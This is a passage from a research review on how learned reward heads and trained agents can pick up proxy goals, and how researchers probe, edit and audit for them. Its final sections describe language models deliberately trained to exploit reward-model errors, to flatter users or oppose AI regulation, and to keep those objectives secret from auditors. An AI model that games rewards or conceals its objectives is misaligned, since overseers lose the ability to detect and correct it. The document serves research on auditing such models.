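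In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so it no longer indicated which response was preferred.

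An ordinary reward model was 59.2% accurate on the main test sets, 11.4 points lower than the same kind of model trained without the phrase. This is roughly the drop we would expect if the phrase had decided every pair in which only one response had it. Such pairs make up 42% of the test data, and following the phrase would get half of them right, so total accuracy would be about 62% if accuracy on the other pairs didn't change. Part of the drop could have another cause, since the experimenters had also fine-tuned the underlying language model on responses that used the phrase.

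CausalRM, the method Yang and colleagues propose, lost only 1.7 points and reached 70.6%. It divides the model's representation of a response into a "causal" code and a "non-causal" code, and computes the score from the causal code alone. An extra network is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal code, while that code is trained to make the prediction fail. A penalty limits how much information the causal code can hold. CausalRM's scores also varied little with response length, unlike those of the other models tested.

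This training cannot guarantee that the "causal" code is actually causal. The method is never told that the phrase is irrelevant, and its evidence for this came from the 36% of training pairs in which the phrase was absent, uninformative or misleading. If the phrase had appeared in every preferred response and no rejected one, a causal code containing only the phrase would have predicted every preference. The limit on information might even have favoured such a code, since a fixed phrase is simpler to represent than the quality of an answer.

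Experimenters can measure such reliance without training a new model. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the preferred response to remove surface properties such as formatting, length or tone, without changing its content or the rejected response. The method records how much the difference between the two responses' scores changes and whether their order reverses. For example, if the preferred response scores 2.0 with bullet points and 0.9 without them, and the rejected one scores 1.2, the difference changes by 1.1 and the order reverses. When no valid rewrite is available, the method records a sensitivity of zero, so a zero can also mean that nobody tested the response. This problem does not arise in mazes, where an experimenter can always recolour the tile without moving the coin.

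## DreamerV3 and MuZero: what their reward predictors know and what their policies do

An accurate reward head helps a world-model agent only if the policy acts on its predictions. Nijjer found that DreamerV3's policy can stop doing this. He trained agents on four MiniGrid tasks in sequence: opening a door with a key, crossing a wall, getting past lava and moving between rooms. The world model had 17 million parameters and the actor 1.8 million, and each main experiment used three seeds. Each agent acted only in its current task, but a replay buffer kept all its earlier experience, and the world model continued to train on it.

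By the end, the agents had lost the wall-crossing task. Their average returns on it were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6, although they still passed the other three. To find out whether the reward head had forgotten the task too, Nijjer calculated

D = mean predicted reward at success steps − mean predicted reward at zero-reward steps

If every success earns 1, a perfect head has a D of 1, and a head that does not distinguish success from failure has a D of 0. The retention ratio is D at the end of the run divided by D at the end of the task's own training phase. For wall-crossing, the ratios were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01. Nijjer had predicted that the head would forget some tasks, and reports that he was wrong.

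He also calculated D on episodes that the degraded actor produced late in the run, including failed ones. It was 0.87, compared with 0.90 on the original test episodes, and the reward head predicted no reward in the failed episodes. The critic's estimates for old tasks had risen slightly, and the continuation head still detected the ends of episodes. In CoinRun, the actor and critic had learned different proxies, whereas here the reward head and critic kept the relevant information and only the actor lost the skill. An agent may therefore not go to the coin even if its reward head has learned "coin".

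The study is small, with one task order for each sequence length, and Nijjer notes that runs with identical seeds sometimes turned out very differently. D also would not show a switch from the coin rule to the tile rule halfway through correlated training, because both rules give a D of 1. An experimenter could detect the switch by calculating D separately for coins on grey tiles and for bare red tiles.

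### Freezing one part of the agent

Nijjer also froze parts of the agent while the rest continued to train on two tasks, without replaying the first. With nothing frozen, the agent's return on the first task fell from 0.96 to 0, 0.27 and 0.12 in the three runs. Freezing the actor after the first task did not help, with returns of 0, 0 and 0.07. The world model had changed how it represented the first task, so the latent states no longer matched those the frozen actor had learned from. Freezing the world model instead of the actor prevented the agent from learning the second task, because the actor learns only from imagined rollouts and the frozen model could generate them only for the first task. Nijjer ran this last test on one seed and ended it early.

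Replay reduced this latent drift but did not remove it. Nijjer measured how strongly old action preferences survived when the final world model re-encoded the old tasks. This margin was −0.25 for the task that the agents forgot, compared with +4.5 and +2.7 for two tasks that were more stable. The reward head stayed accurate because it trained alongside the latent state and adjusted to the changes.

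He did not test a frozen reward head, but it reads the same latent state and should have the same problem. Suppose a head relies on one number in the latent state that is high when the agent reaches a coin. If further training changes what that number represents, the head's predictions will change even though its weights have not, and the head could appear to have learned a proxy. To preserve a reward head for a separated test, an experimenter has to save the entire world model from the same moment.

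Another experiment tested whether the final world model had enough information to restore the lost skill. Nijjer froze the model and retrained only the actor, on imagined rollouts that began from stored wall-crossing states. DreamerV3's usual actor–critic training failed on all three seeds in 20,000 updates. One agent's return reached 0.84 and then fell to 0.38, another's dropped to 0, and the third's never exceeded 0.57. Nijjer then used the reward head and critic to score the rollouts and trained the actor to copy the highest-scoring quarter. This restored the skill on all three seeds within 7,500 updates. The usual training method therefore caused the failure in this case, though Nijjer has not tested why. He suggests that the critic may have overestimated returns or the updates may have been too erratic.

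### Imagined trajectories that continue after the end

Nijjer's original score was the sum of the predicted rewards over 15 imagined steps plus the critic's estimate for the last state. But episodes in the lava task last about 10 steps, and 99.7% of the imagined trajectories ended before step 15. The score therefore included predictions for latent states beyond the end, and the world model had never trained on those states. As a result, the score ranked trajectories little better than chance, and the agent walked into lava in 10% to 38% of the trajectories that the actor copied.

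His first correction gave less weight to predictions made after the episode had probably ended. In longer tasks, this almost exactly reversed the ranking. Trajectories that reached the goal lost credit because they ended, while those that wandered kept the critic's optimistic estimate. The rule that worked puts achieved reward first:

achieved = Σ γᵗ p(t) r(t)

score = 10 × [achieved > 0.3] + achieved + γᴴ p(H) V(H)

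Here p(t) is the probability that the episode is still running at step t, r(t) is the predicted reward, V(H) is the critic's estimate at horizon H, and the bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In Nijjer's offline check, this rule ranked every successful trajectory above every failure.

The coin-and-tile mazes would present the same difficulty, since each episode ends at the coin and any later prediction is meaningless. Unlike Nijjer's tasks, they also leave it unclear which feature the continuation head learns, because in correlated training the red tile predicts the end of the episode as well as the reward. The continuation head could learn either the coin or the tile, and it need not learn the same feature as the reward head. If the reward head learned the tile and the continuation head learned the coin, an imagined agent could stand on a bare red tile and collect a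 reward of 1 at every step until the horizon. If the reward head learned the coin and the continuation head learned the tile, the model would predict that a bare red tile ends the episode without reward, and a planner would avoid it. A test that separates the coin from the tile should therefore record both the reward and continuation predictions.

### What reconstruction keeps

Whether a reward head can use a feature at all depends on what the rest of the training loss preserves. For DreamerV3, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, write the part of the loss that covers the three outputs as

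L = −ln p(image) − ln p(reward) − ln p(continuation)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to what actually happened. A 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers and the reward is a single number, so the image can easily dominate. *HarmonyDream* (2023) found that either image or reward prediction can dominate the training of a world model, and it adjusts their weights automatically to keep them in balance. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, blocking the reward signal from shaping the latent state improved performance on 15 games, reduced it on 22 and made no difference on 18. The latent state evidently contained much of what the agent needed without any help from the reward.

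*MuDreamer* (2024) describes reconstruction as forcing all the information in an observation through the hidden state. The loss is meant to do this, but a real decoder makes errors, and some errors barely increase the loss. In a 64-by-64 image, a coin of 4 by 4 pixels covers 0.4% of the area and a tile of 8 by 8 pixels covers 1.6%, so a model that leaves out the coin can still reconstruct the image almost perfectly.

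In the video game *Pong*, the ball similarly sometimes disappears from the frames that DreamerV3's world model generates. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found this in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* by freezing the world models of five trained agents and letting an outside policy play inside them. They then trained new policies from scratch inside each frozen model and tested them in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. The policy trained inside DreamerV3's model averaged −20.9, compared with −5.5 for the original DreamerV3 agent. The new policies did worse than the originals in 23 of 26 Atari games.

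Nijjer's frozen model was good enough to restore a skill with a different training method, so the fault there lay in how the actor learned. Lu and colleagues' evidence points more towards the model. They added a second image loss that covers only the ball:

L(ball) = Σ m (x − x̂)² / Σ m

where x is the true pixel value, x̂ is the reconstruction, and m is 1 for pixels that belong to the ball and 0 for all others. Because this is an average over the ball's pixels, a small ball counts as much as a large one. They tested the change by training policies directly on images from frozen models. For DreamerV3, the average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4, and three of the other four models also improved. The scores were still poor, so the missing ball was only part of the problem. An experimenter could use the same loss to make sure that a small coin survives in the latent state, without telling the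 reward head to use it.

A world model can also miss an important object when it spends its capacity on a large background that is predictable but irrelevant to the task. Hutson and colleagues gave a simulated running cheetah a background of coloured squares that depended only on the elapsed time and the agent's last action. DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the squares accurately but blurred the cheetah or replaced it with background. Its average score was 158, compared with 521 on the plain version of the task. When the same backgrounds appeared in random order, the agent learned an effective policy, so the problem was their predictable order rather than the images themselves.

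### What MuZero can leave out

MuZero has no image loss. At each imagined step, its training compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted policy with the moves that the search preferred, and the predicted value with an estimate of future reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, studied what a model needs in order to get such predictions right. They call a model "proper value equivalent" for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment. Suppose the state has two parts, x and y, and for every policy in the set

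v(x, y) = v(x)

The model can then treat y in any way without changing any value. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that matches the values of all policies yields an optimal policy, no matter how much else it leaves out. They also show that, under mild assumptions, minimizing MuZero's loss reduces an upper bound on the error in these values.

Across all possible mazes, y could be the colour of the floor, because only the coin affects reward. The proof would then allow the model to leave out the red tile but not the coin. In the correlated mazes, however, the model could leave out the coin instead, since the tile gives the coin's position. The guarantee of an optimal policy applies only to the environment whose values the model matches, so it would not cover mazes with the coin on a grey tile.

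In practice, MuZero can lose information it needs. Anand, Walker and colleagues tested it on Procgen in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), training on 500 levels of each game and testing on new ones. To see what the latent state contained, they trained a separate decoder on it without letting the decoder influence the agent. In *Chaser*, the decoder could recover the character's precise position from plain MuZero's latent state at the current step, but not five steps ahead. When they added reconstruction to the agent's own training, the model could predict the character's position over several steps.

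Their average scores, on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible, show how much such extra training helped on the new levels:

| Agent | Test score |
|---|---|
| Similar agent without a model | 0.36 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also learns to recognize which future frames follow from the present | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own future latent states | 0.64 |

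With only 10 training levels, the additions barely helped. They also brought no clear benefit when Anand and colleagues tested agents on robot-arm tasks with unfamiliar reward functions. One suggested reason is that MuZero's latent state may over-represent the features that matter for the training tasks. The Procgen scores alone are not enough to tell whether an agent has the intended goal. In ordinary CoinRun levels, for instance, an agent that has only learned to go right can score highly.

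In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues compared the total discounted reward that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total that the environment gave. In two simple control tasks and the Atari game *Breakout*, the errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew with length, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They were larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

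This complicates a test that separates the coin from the red tile. If a MuZero agent usually heads for red tiles, it is unlikely to turn towards a coin on a grey tile, and the model may predict the reward for that sequence of actions poorly for reasons unrelated to coins or tiles. Using the reward prediction for only the single step onto the coin would avoid most of the accumulated error.

It also weakens the link between MuZero's reward predictions and its behaviour. When the search chooses which branch to explore, it adds to the estimated value of each action a bonus of

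c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the policy network gives to the action, N(a) is the number of visits to it so far, N is the total number of visits to all actions, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the network gives a probability of 98% to the path towards a red tile and 2% to the path towards a coin, and the value estimates are equal. The search then tries the coin's path for the first time only after about 48 visits to the other. With the 50 simulations per move that MuZero uses in Atari, it would hardly look at the coin, even if the reward head had learned the coin rule.

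He and colleagues found that the policy network's guidance protects the agent from errors in its own model by keeping the search closer to sequences that the model can predict. When they gave every action the same probability and estimated values with random play inside the model, the search failed completely in *Breakout* and in one of the control tasks. An experimenter who removed the guidance to make behaviour reflect the reward head more directly might therefore get an agent that cannot play at all.

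### Decoding a feature and finding out whether the head uses it

A standard way to look for a feature inside a network is to train a probe, a small model that tries to predict the feature from the network's internal numbers. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on *Breakout* and *Pong*: IRIS, which turns images into discrete tokens and predicts the next ones, and DIAMOND, which generates frames by gradually removing noise. R² is the share of variation that a probe explains. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a score below 0 means the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

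In *Breakout*, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. Linear probes on the raw pixels scored −1.31, so the world models had made the ball's position much easier to extract. Paddle scores were nearly perfect in both models, but probes on the raw pixels scored 0.9989, so a high probe score is informative only when compared with the score on the raw input.

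Zhang then shifted IRIS's activations along the direction a probe had found and measured how much the predicted tokens changed. Larger shifts caused larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. But larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A more informative result is that shifts along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of shifts along the ball's. These tests measured changes in the predicted tokens, not in a predicted reward.

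In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) found small subnetworks that were enough for full performance on memory tasks, in one case with 0.16% of the original parameters. Editing the agent's behaviour through these subnetworks succeeded 90% of the time on average. Because the edits changed behaviour, they are stronger evidence than a probe that the agent uses the information it encodes, but they concern how the agent acts, not what its reward head predicts.

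A model may also predict poorly what happens next, even when probes can decode the state from it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared the latent states that a model imagines with those it infers from the real observations after the same actions. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, DreamerV3's agreement after 10 steps was 95% when it received the exact physical state and 64% when it received images. Averages over three simple tasks show that DreamerV3 and another agent, TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards despite inaccurate rollouts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also added noise to a perfect model's transitions in a simulation. Probes still decoded the state perfectly, but the agent's reward fell.

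Another weakness of probes is that, when the coin and tile are correlated in training, a probe meant to detect the coin can succeed by detecting the tile, just as the reward head can. The experimenter has to train the probe on mazes where the two features occur separately. Even then, both features may be easy to decode while the reward head uses only one. Vasudeva and colleagues found this in image classifiers, where retraining only the last layer recovered a feature that the output had mostly ignored.

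A better way to test whether the reward head uses a feature is to change the feature and see whether the predicted reward changes. For DreamerV3, the experimenter should recolour the tile in every image of the episode, not only the last, because the memory vector already contains information from the earlier images. They should then run the whole recoloured episode through the world model with the same actions and compare the predicted reward at the last step with the prediction for the original episode. Shifting the latent state along a probe's direction can add evidence about where the feature is represented, provided that random shifts of the same size have much less effect on the predicted reward.

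Together, the two measurements narrow down the cause of a wrong prediction. If a probe can find the coin but the head doesn't use it, retraining the head on separated examples may be enough. If neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe can find the coin, the encoder probably has to change first.

### World models that ignore distractions

Much recent work tries to keep irrelevant detail out of the latent state, and some of it removes the decoder. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two variants that have no decoder. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's summary of the next image, and R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the encoder's summary of the current image. The Zenke Lab announced another variant, Dreamer-CDP, in 2026. It predicts compact internal representations, and the lab reports that it closes the performance gap between agents with and without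 reconstruction. An agent without a decoder may keep less information about both the coin and the tile, but researchers would have to measure how much it keeps about each.

Other methods keep the decoder and try to identify what is relevant. Hutson and colleagues' method weights each pixel's reconstruction error by how strongly that pixel influences the actor's choice, averaged over the object containing the pixel. A tenth of the weight stays uniform so that the model doesn't lose everything else. The method also discourages the image encoder from storing the agent's last action, which the model already receives directly. On the cheetah task with the predictable background, the method raised DreamerV3's average score from 158 to 383. Hutson and colleagues ran three seeds per task, and on a harder hopping task only one run learned a successful policy.

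Two earlier methods in their comparison define relevance differently. Task Informed Abstractions separates reward-related features from the rest, and Denoised MDPs also considers whether the agent can control a feature. Neither did reliably well with the predictable background. *CausalDreamer* (2026) points to a theoretical objection to Denoised MDPs: an agent needs every variable that affects reward, including those it cannot control.

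None of these definitions separates a proxy from the intended feature when the two are correlated in training. The red tile predicts reward perfectly, so reward gives a filter no basis for removing it. Control doesn't distinguish the two features either, because the agent controls neither the colour of the floor nor the position of the coin. A filter could even make the proxy harder to correct. If the actor already steers by red tiles, Hutson and colleagues' weighting would give the tile more of the image loss and the coin less, and the latent state could stop representing the coin. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) warns more generally that latent states shaped by reward may fail to preserve what an agent needs for a new task. In the maze, that would include the information needed to learn the right goal once the coin and the tile no longer appear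 together.

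## Networks with no labelled reward output: hidden objectives and learned planning

Most trained networks have no reward head. A language model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, and the CoinRun agents output action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. If such a network pursues a goal, no label shows which part represents the goal, and there may be no such part. Success at reading a reward head might therefore be little evidence that the same methods would work on these networks.

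The worrying case is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for plans that score well on an internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls this objective the mesa-objective and counts a network as an optimizer only if it represents the objective explicitly. A bottle cap usefully keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. The mesa-objective is distinct from the behavioural objective, which is the objective a perfect observer would infer from the system's actions.

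The paper's example is a variant of the coin and red tile examples. The agent earns its reward at doors. All the doors are red in training, but later mazes contain blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

World-model agents fit this definition awkwardly. A footnote in the paper describes TreeQN, a network with a built-in tree search, as an optimizer "by design". MuZero is one too, since its designers supplied both the search and the reward output. Training also corrects a reward head directly, but it can correct a mesa-objective only through the actions the objective leads to.

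DreamerV3 fits the definition less closely because its actor doesn't plan ahead when it acts. The reward head is part of the actor's training objective, so reading it shows what training rewarded the actor for, but not whether the actor has a mesa-objective of its own.

### A maze network with more than one goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network of one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner, and in some mazes it reached neither.

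To find out what determined the mouse's choice, the researchers examined 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the mouse more than the length of the walk would explain. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze influences which one it pursues. An experimenter who tested the mouse only with nearby cheese could easily have concluded that it had learned the intended goal.

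About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By inspecting them, the researchers found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. This changed the most probable action at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. These 11 channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, along with some other information.

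Changing just one of the 32,768 values at this stage often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. The researchers measured control by the average probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese gave even more control, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

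These channels differ from a reward head because they encode where the cheese is, but not how much weight it gets relative to the corner. Editing them is more like moving the cheese than changing the reward for reaching it. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese, and the mouse often acted as if it could not see the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. In a linear reward head, by contrast, raising the weight on the coin would increase the predicted reward for reaching it, and lowering the weight would decrease that reward.

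### Trying to isolate an objective in the weights

An informal experiment met a similar problem when it tried to find an objective by comparing weights. The procedure first trains an agent on reward A until it knows its environment well, which gives weights M_A. It then trains the same agent on reward B in the same environment, which gives weights M_B. If only the objective changed in the second stage, the difference between the two sets of weights would isolate that change. Subtracting the difference from the first set,

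M* = M_A − (M_B − M_A) = 2M_A − M_B

should then produce an agent that avoids reward B. The subtraction also damages the agent's skills, so the procedure retrains it briefly on reward A. The retrained agent showed no visible tendency to avoid reward B.

There are at least two possible reasons. The second stage of training probably changes the agent's habits and its representation of the environment as well as any objective. Even if the difference in weights contained the objective, reversing that difference would not necessarily reverse its effect on behaviour. The result is evidence against this simple method, but averaging over many different second rewards might work better by cancelling out the unrelated changes.

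Small agents may have a collection of heuristics rather than a single objective to isolate. Different situations would activate different heuristics, such as "go up and right" or "turn towards cheese when it is close". The maze network fits this description well. Whether such an agent pursues a coin or a red tile might depend on how close it is to the coin.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical still. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the observer models the system. In their example, a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Part of what makes cheese its goal lies in the environment, so examining the mouse's internal states would not be enough to identify that goal.

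Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither type of classifier did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since very different weights can serve the same goal, so there would be no common pattern for a detector to find.

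The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because these networks sorted data points and did not act in an environment, so they had goals only in a loose sense. Raw weights are also hard to interpret, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the weights without changing what the network computes. It would probably have been much easier to tell the networks apart by running each one on examples from both tasks.

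With a reward head, the experimenter can avoid part of this dispute by recording the predicted reward for a coin on a grey tile and for a bare red tile, without deciding what it means to want a coin. The yellow mouse example still applies, because a head that passes this test might predict reward for any small yellow disc, and checking for that would take another test.

### A Sokoban network that learned to plan

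In the maze network, researchers found a goal's location but no planning. Roughly the opposite is true of DRC, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. DRC has about 1.3 million parameters and three layers with memory, which process each observation three times before a move. It has no separate world model, and its designers did not build in a search. During training, it earned 1 point for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

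In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count such an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read only the board. The predicted pushes formed connected paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaced paths that turned out to be blocked. Editing the memory could make the agent form and carry out a different plan.

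In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested this on difficult levels. A probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Editing the network's memory to change a predicted push had the intended effect 49% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the edit worked for any direction that did not obviously trap the box.

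The researchers also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. The plan in its memory improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they gave the network six extra rounds of processing before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. An observer who judged the agent only by the efficiency of its path might mistake the circling for a loss of skill.

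The evidence about the network's objective is weaker. In the 2024 study, the researchers looked for a representation of each plan's value but did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. If they are right, it would not meet the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later traced the plan to individual channels. Of the network's 96 memory channels, 59 help store paths. A high value at a square in one of these channels means a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still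 reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network starts paths at the boxes and targets and extends them a few squares at a time. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop. If two paths lead in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks with different random seeds.

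Their study also found that the earlier probes had given some weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan, just as a reward head can give weight to a red tile. Directly editing the path channels changed the agent's action more reliably than using the probes. For channels that represent the agent's own movements, the success rate was 53%, compared with 21% for the corresponding probe.

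On this evidence, the 2025 study concludes that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and identifies the path channels as the network's learned value function. The same group's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function". The caution seems justified because the path channels don't represent length. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a longer path should have a lower value. The network still usually takes the shorter path, because that path connects the box to the target first. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

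The network normally takes the shorter route, but someone who read its path channels as a reward head would conclude that it is indifferent to length, because the preference exists only in how the planning process unfolds over time. The case for learned planning is therefore strong, though whether the network has an "explicitly represented" objective depends on how broadly one uses the phrase.

These studies also did not test which of two possible goals a network had learned. If every target in training had been on a red tile, the network might have learned to begin its backward paths from the red tiles instead of the targets. To find out by inspection, a researcher would first have to know that the network plans with backward paths, and then examine the connections that begin them.

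### Four teams and a hidden objective

Language models add another difficulty because training can teach them to deny having an objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a blind test that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2025. One group trained a version of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four teams that knew nothing about the objective tried to find it.

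The objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it. The group first trained the model on documents that described 52 fictional errors in reward models. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors.

At that point, the model might have learned either 47 separate habits or to do whatever reward models favour. The remaining five errors distinguished between these explanations, because the model began to exploit them too, along with new errors it read about in news articles included in the prompt. A model trained without the documents did this much less. The procedure resembles training an agent where two possible goals are correlated and then testing it where they are separated, except that the experimenters had used the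 documents to encourage one of the two outcomes.

Finally, the group trained the model to keep its objective secret. The teams had to explain one of its odd habits, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list more than 90% of the related behaviours. The next table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional errors.

| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
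|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Features inside the model | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Features inside the model and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

The features came from sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into components that people can often interpret. An auditor prefills an answer by writing its first words and letting the model continue. One team wrote an opening in which the model seemed to be listing what it should remember not to mention, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models.

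The times are a poor guide to which method is best. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team. One member found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the others had started, so the organizers split the team to let the rest continue. All three successful teams also relied on finding the documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the main training collection. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, which doesn't use the model, ranked one of the documents 20th for the first team's query.

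In some cases, features inside the model worked better than a search of the training data. When the researchers started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate, the search usually failed, but the relevant feature could still lead them to the documents. Marks and colleagues conclude that such tools can help in principle, but that they would need more blind tests to know whether the tools help in practice.

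The documents stated the secret outright, which may have made the game unrealistically easy for anyone with the training data. The coin-and-tile mazes contain no such statement. An auditor who searched them would learn that the coin and the tile always coincide, but not which one the network had learned to use.

### Traces of fine-tuning

Deliberately training an objective into a network can also leave evidence inside it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 language models that the team or other researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some gave harmful advice, some hid a secret word, and one preferred cats.

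Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations between the two at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words). When they translated these differences into words, many of the words concerned the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote made it produce text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

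A language model acting as an auditor received this information and could ask the fine-tuned model and its original five questions. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best auditor without the information, which could ask 50 questions. When a more detailed description was required, the auditor with the information succeeded for 30% of the models and the best auditor without it for 1%.

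Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every fine-tuning example concerns baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking whatever the text is about. Removing the difference from the activations made models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. In two of the three models tested, it also made them better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace.

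A detector can therefore score well on planted objectives by detecting how the experimenters planted them. As with the coin and the red tile, the objective and the traces of narrow fine-tuning always occur together in the test models, so a good score doesn't show which one the detector relies on. An objective that emerged gradually from varied training might leave no such traces, and the detector could miss it.

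Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakens the traces. Even one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents made a large difference. With equal amounts of each, no auditor averaged above 2 on a 1-to-5 grading scale. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one of the three tested, so experimenters may have to choose between a realistic test and a strongly planted objective.

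### A larger test with varied training

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) respond to this concern in *AuditBench* by varying how they plant a behaviour. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, with either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the model not to confess, by one of two methods. The combinations give 56 models.

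An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used another language model to write many different passages for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

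That average depends heavily on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. For models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. For models trained on demonstrations, the gains were much smaller, and they largely disappeared when the experimenters used the stronger method of preventing confessions. Similarly, tools that read or edit activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents with the weaker method, but made little difference for the corresponding models trained on demonstrations. Both kinds of tool would have looked much better if the benchmark had included only models trained on documents.

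Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can reveal useful evidence without helping the auditing agent. The agent sometimes used a tool too little, missed the relevant results, or failed to turn them into a correct guess. A test of a detector should therefore measure the quality of its evidence separately from the quality of the conclusions an auditor draws from it.

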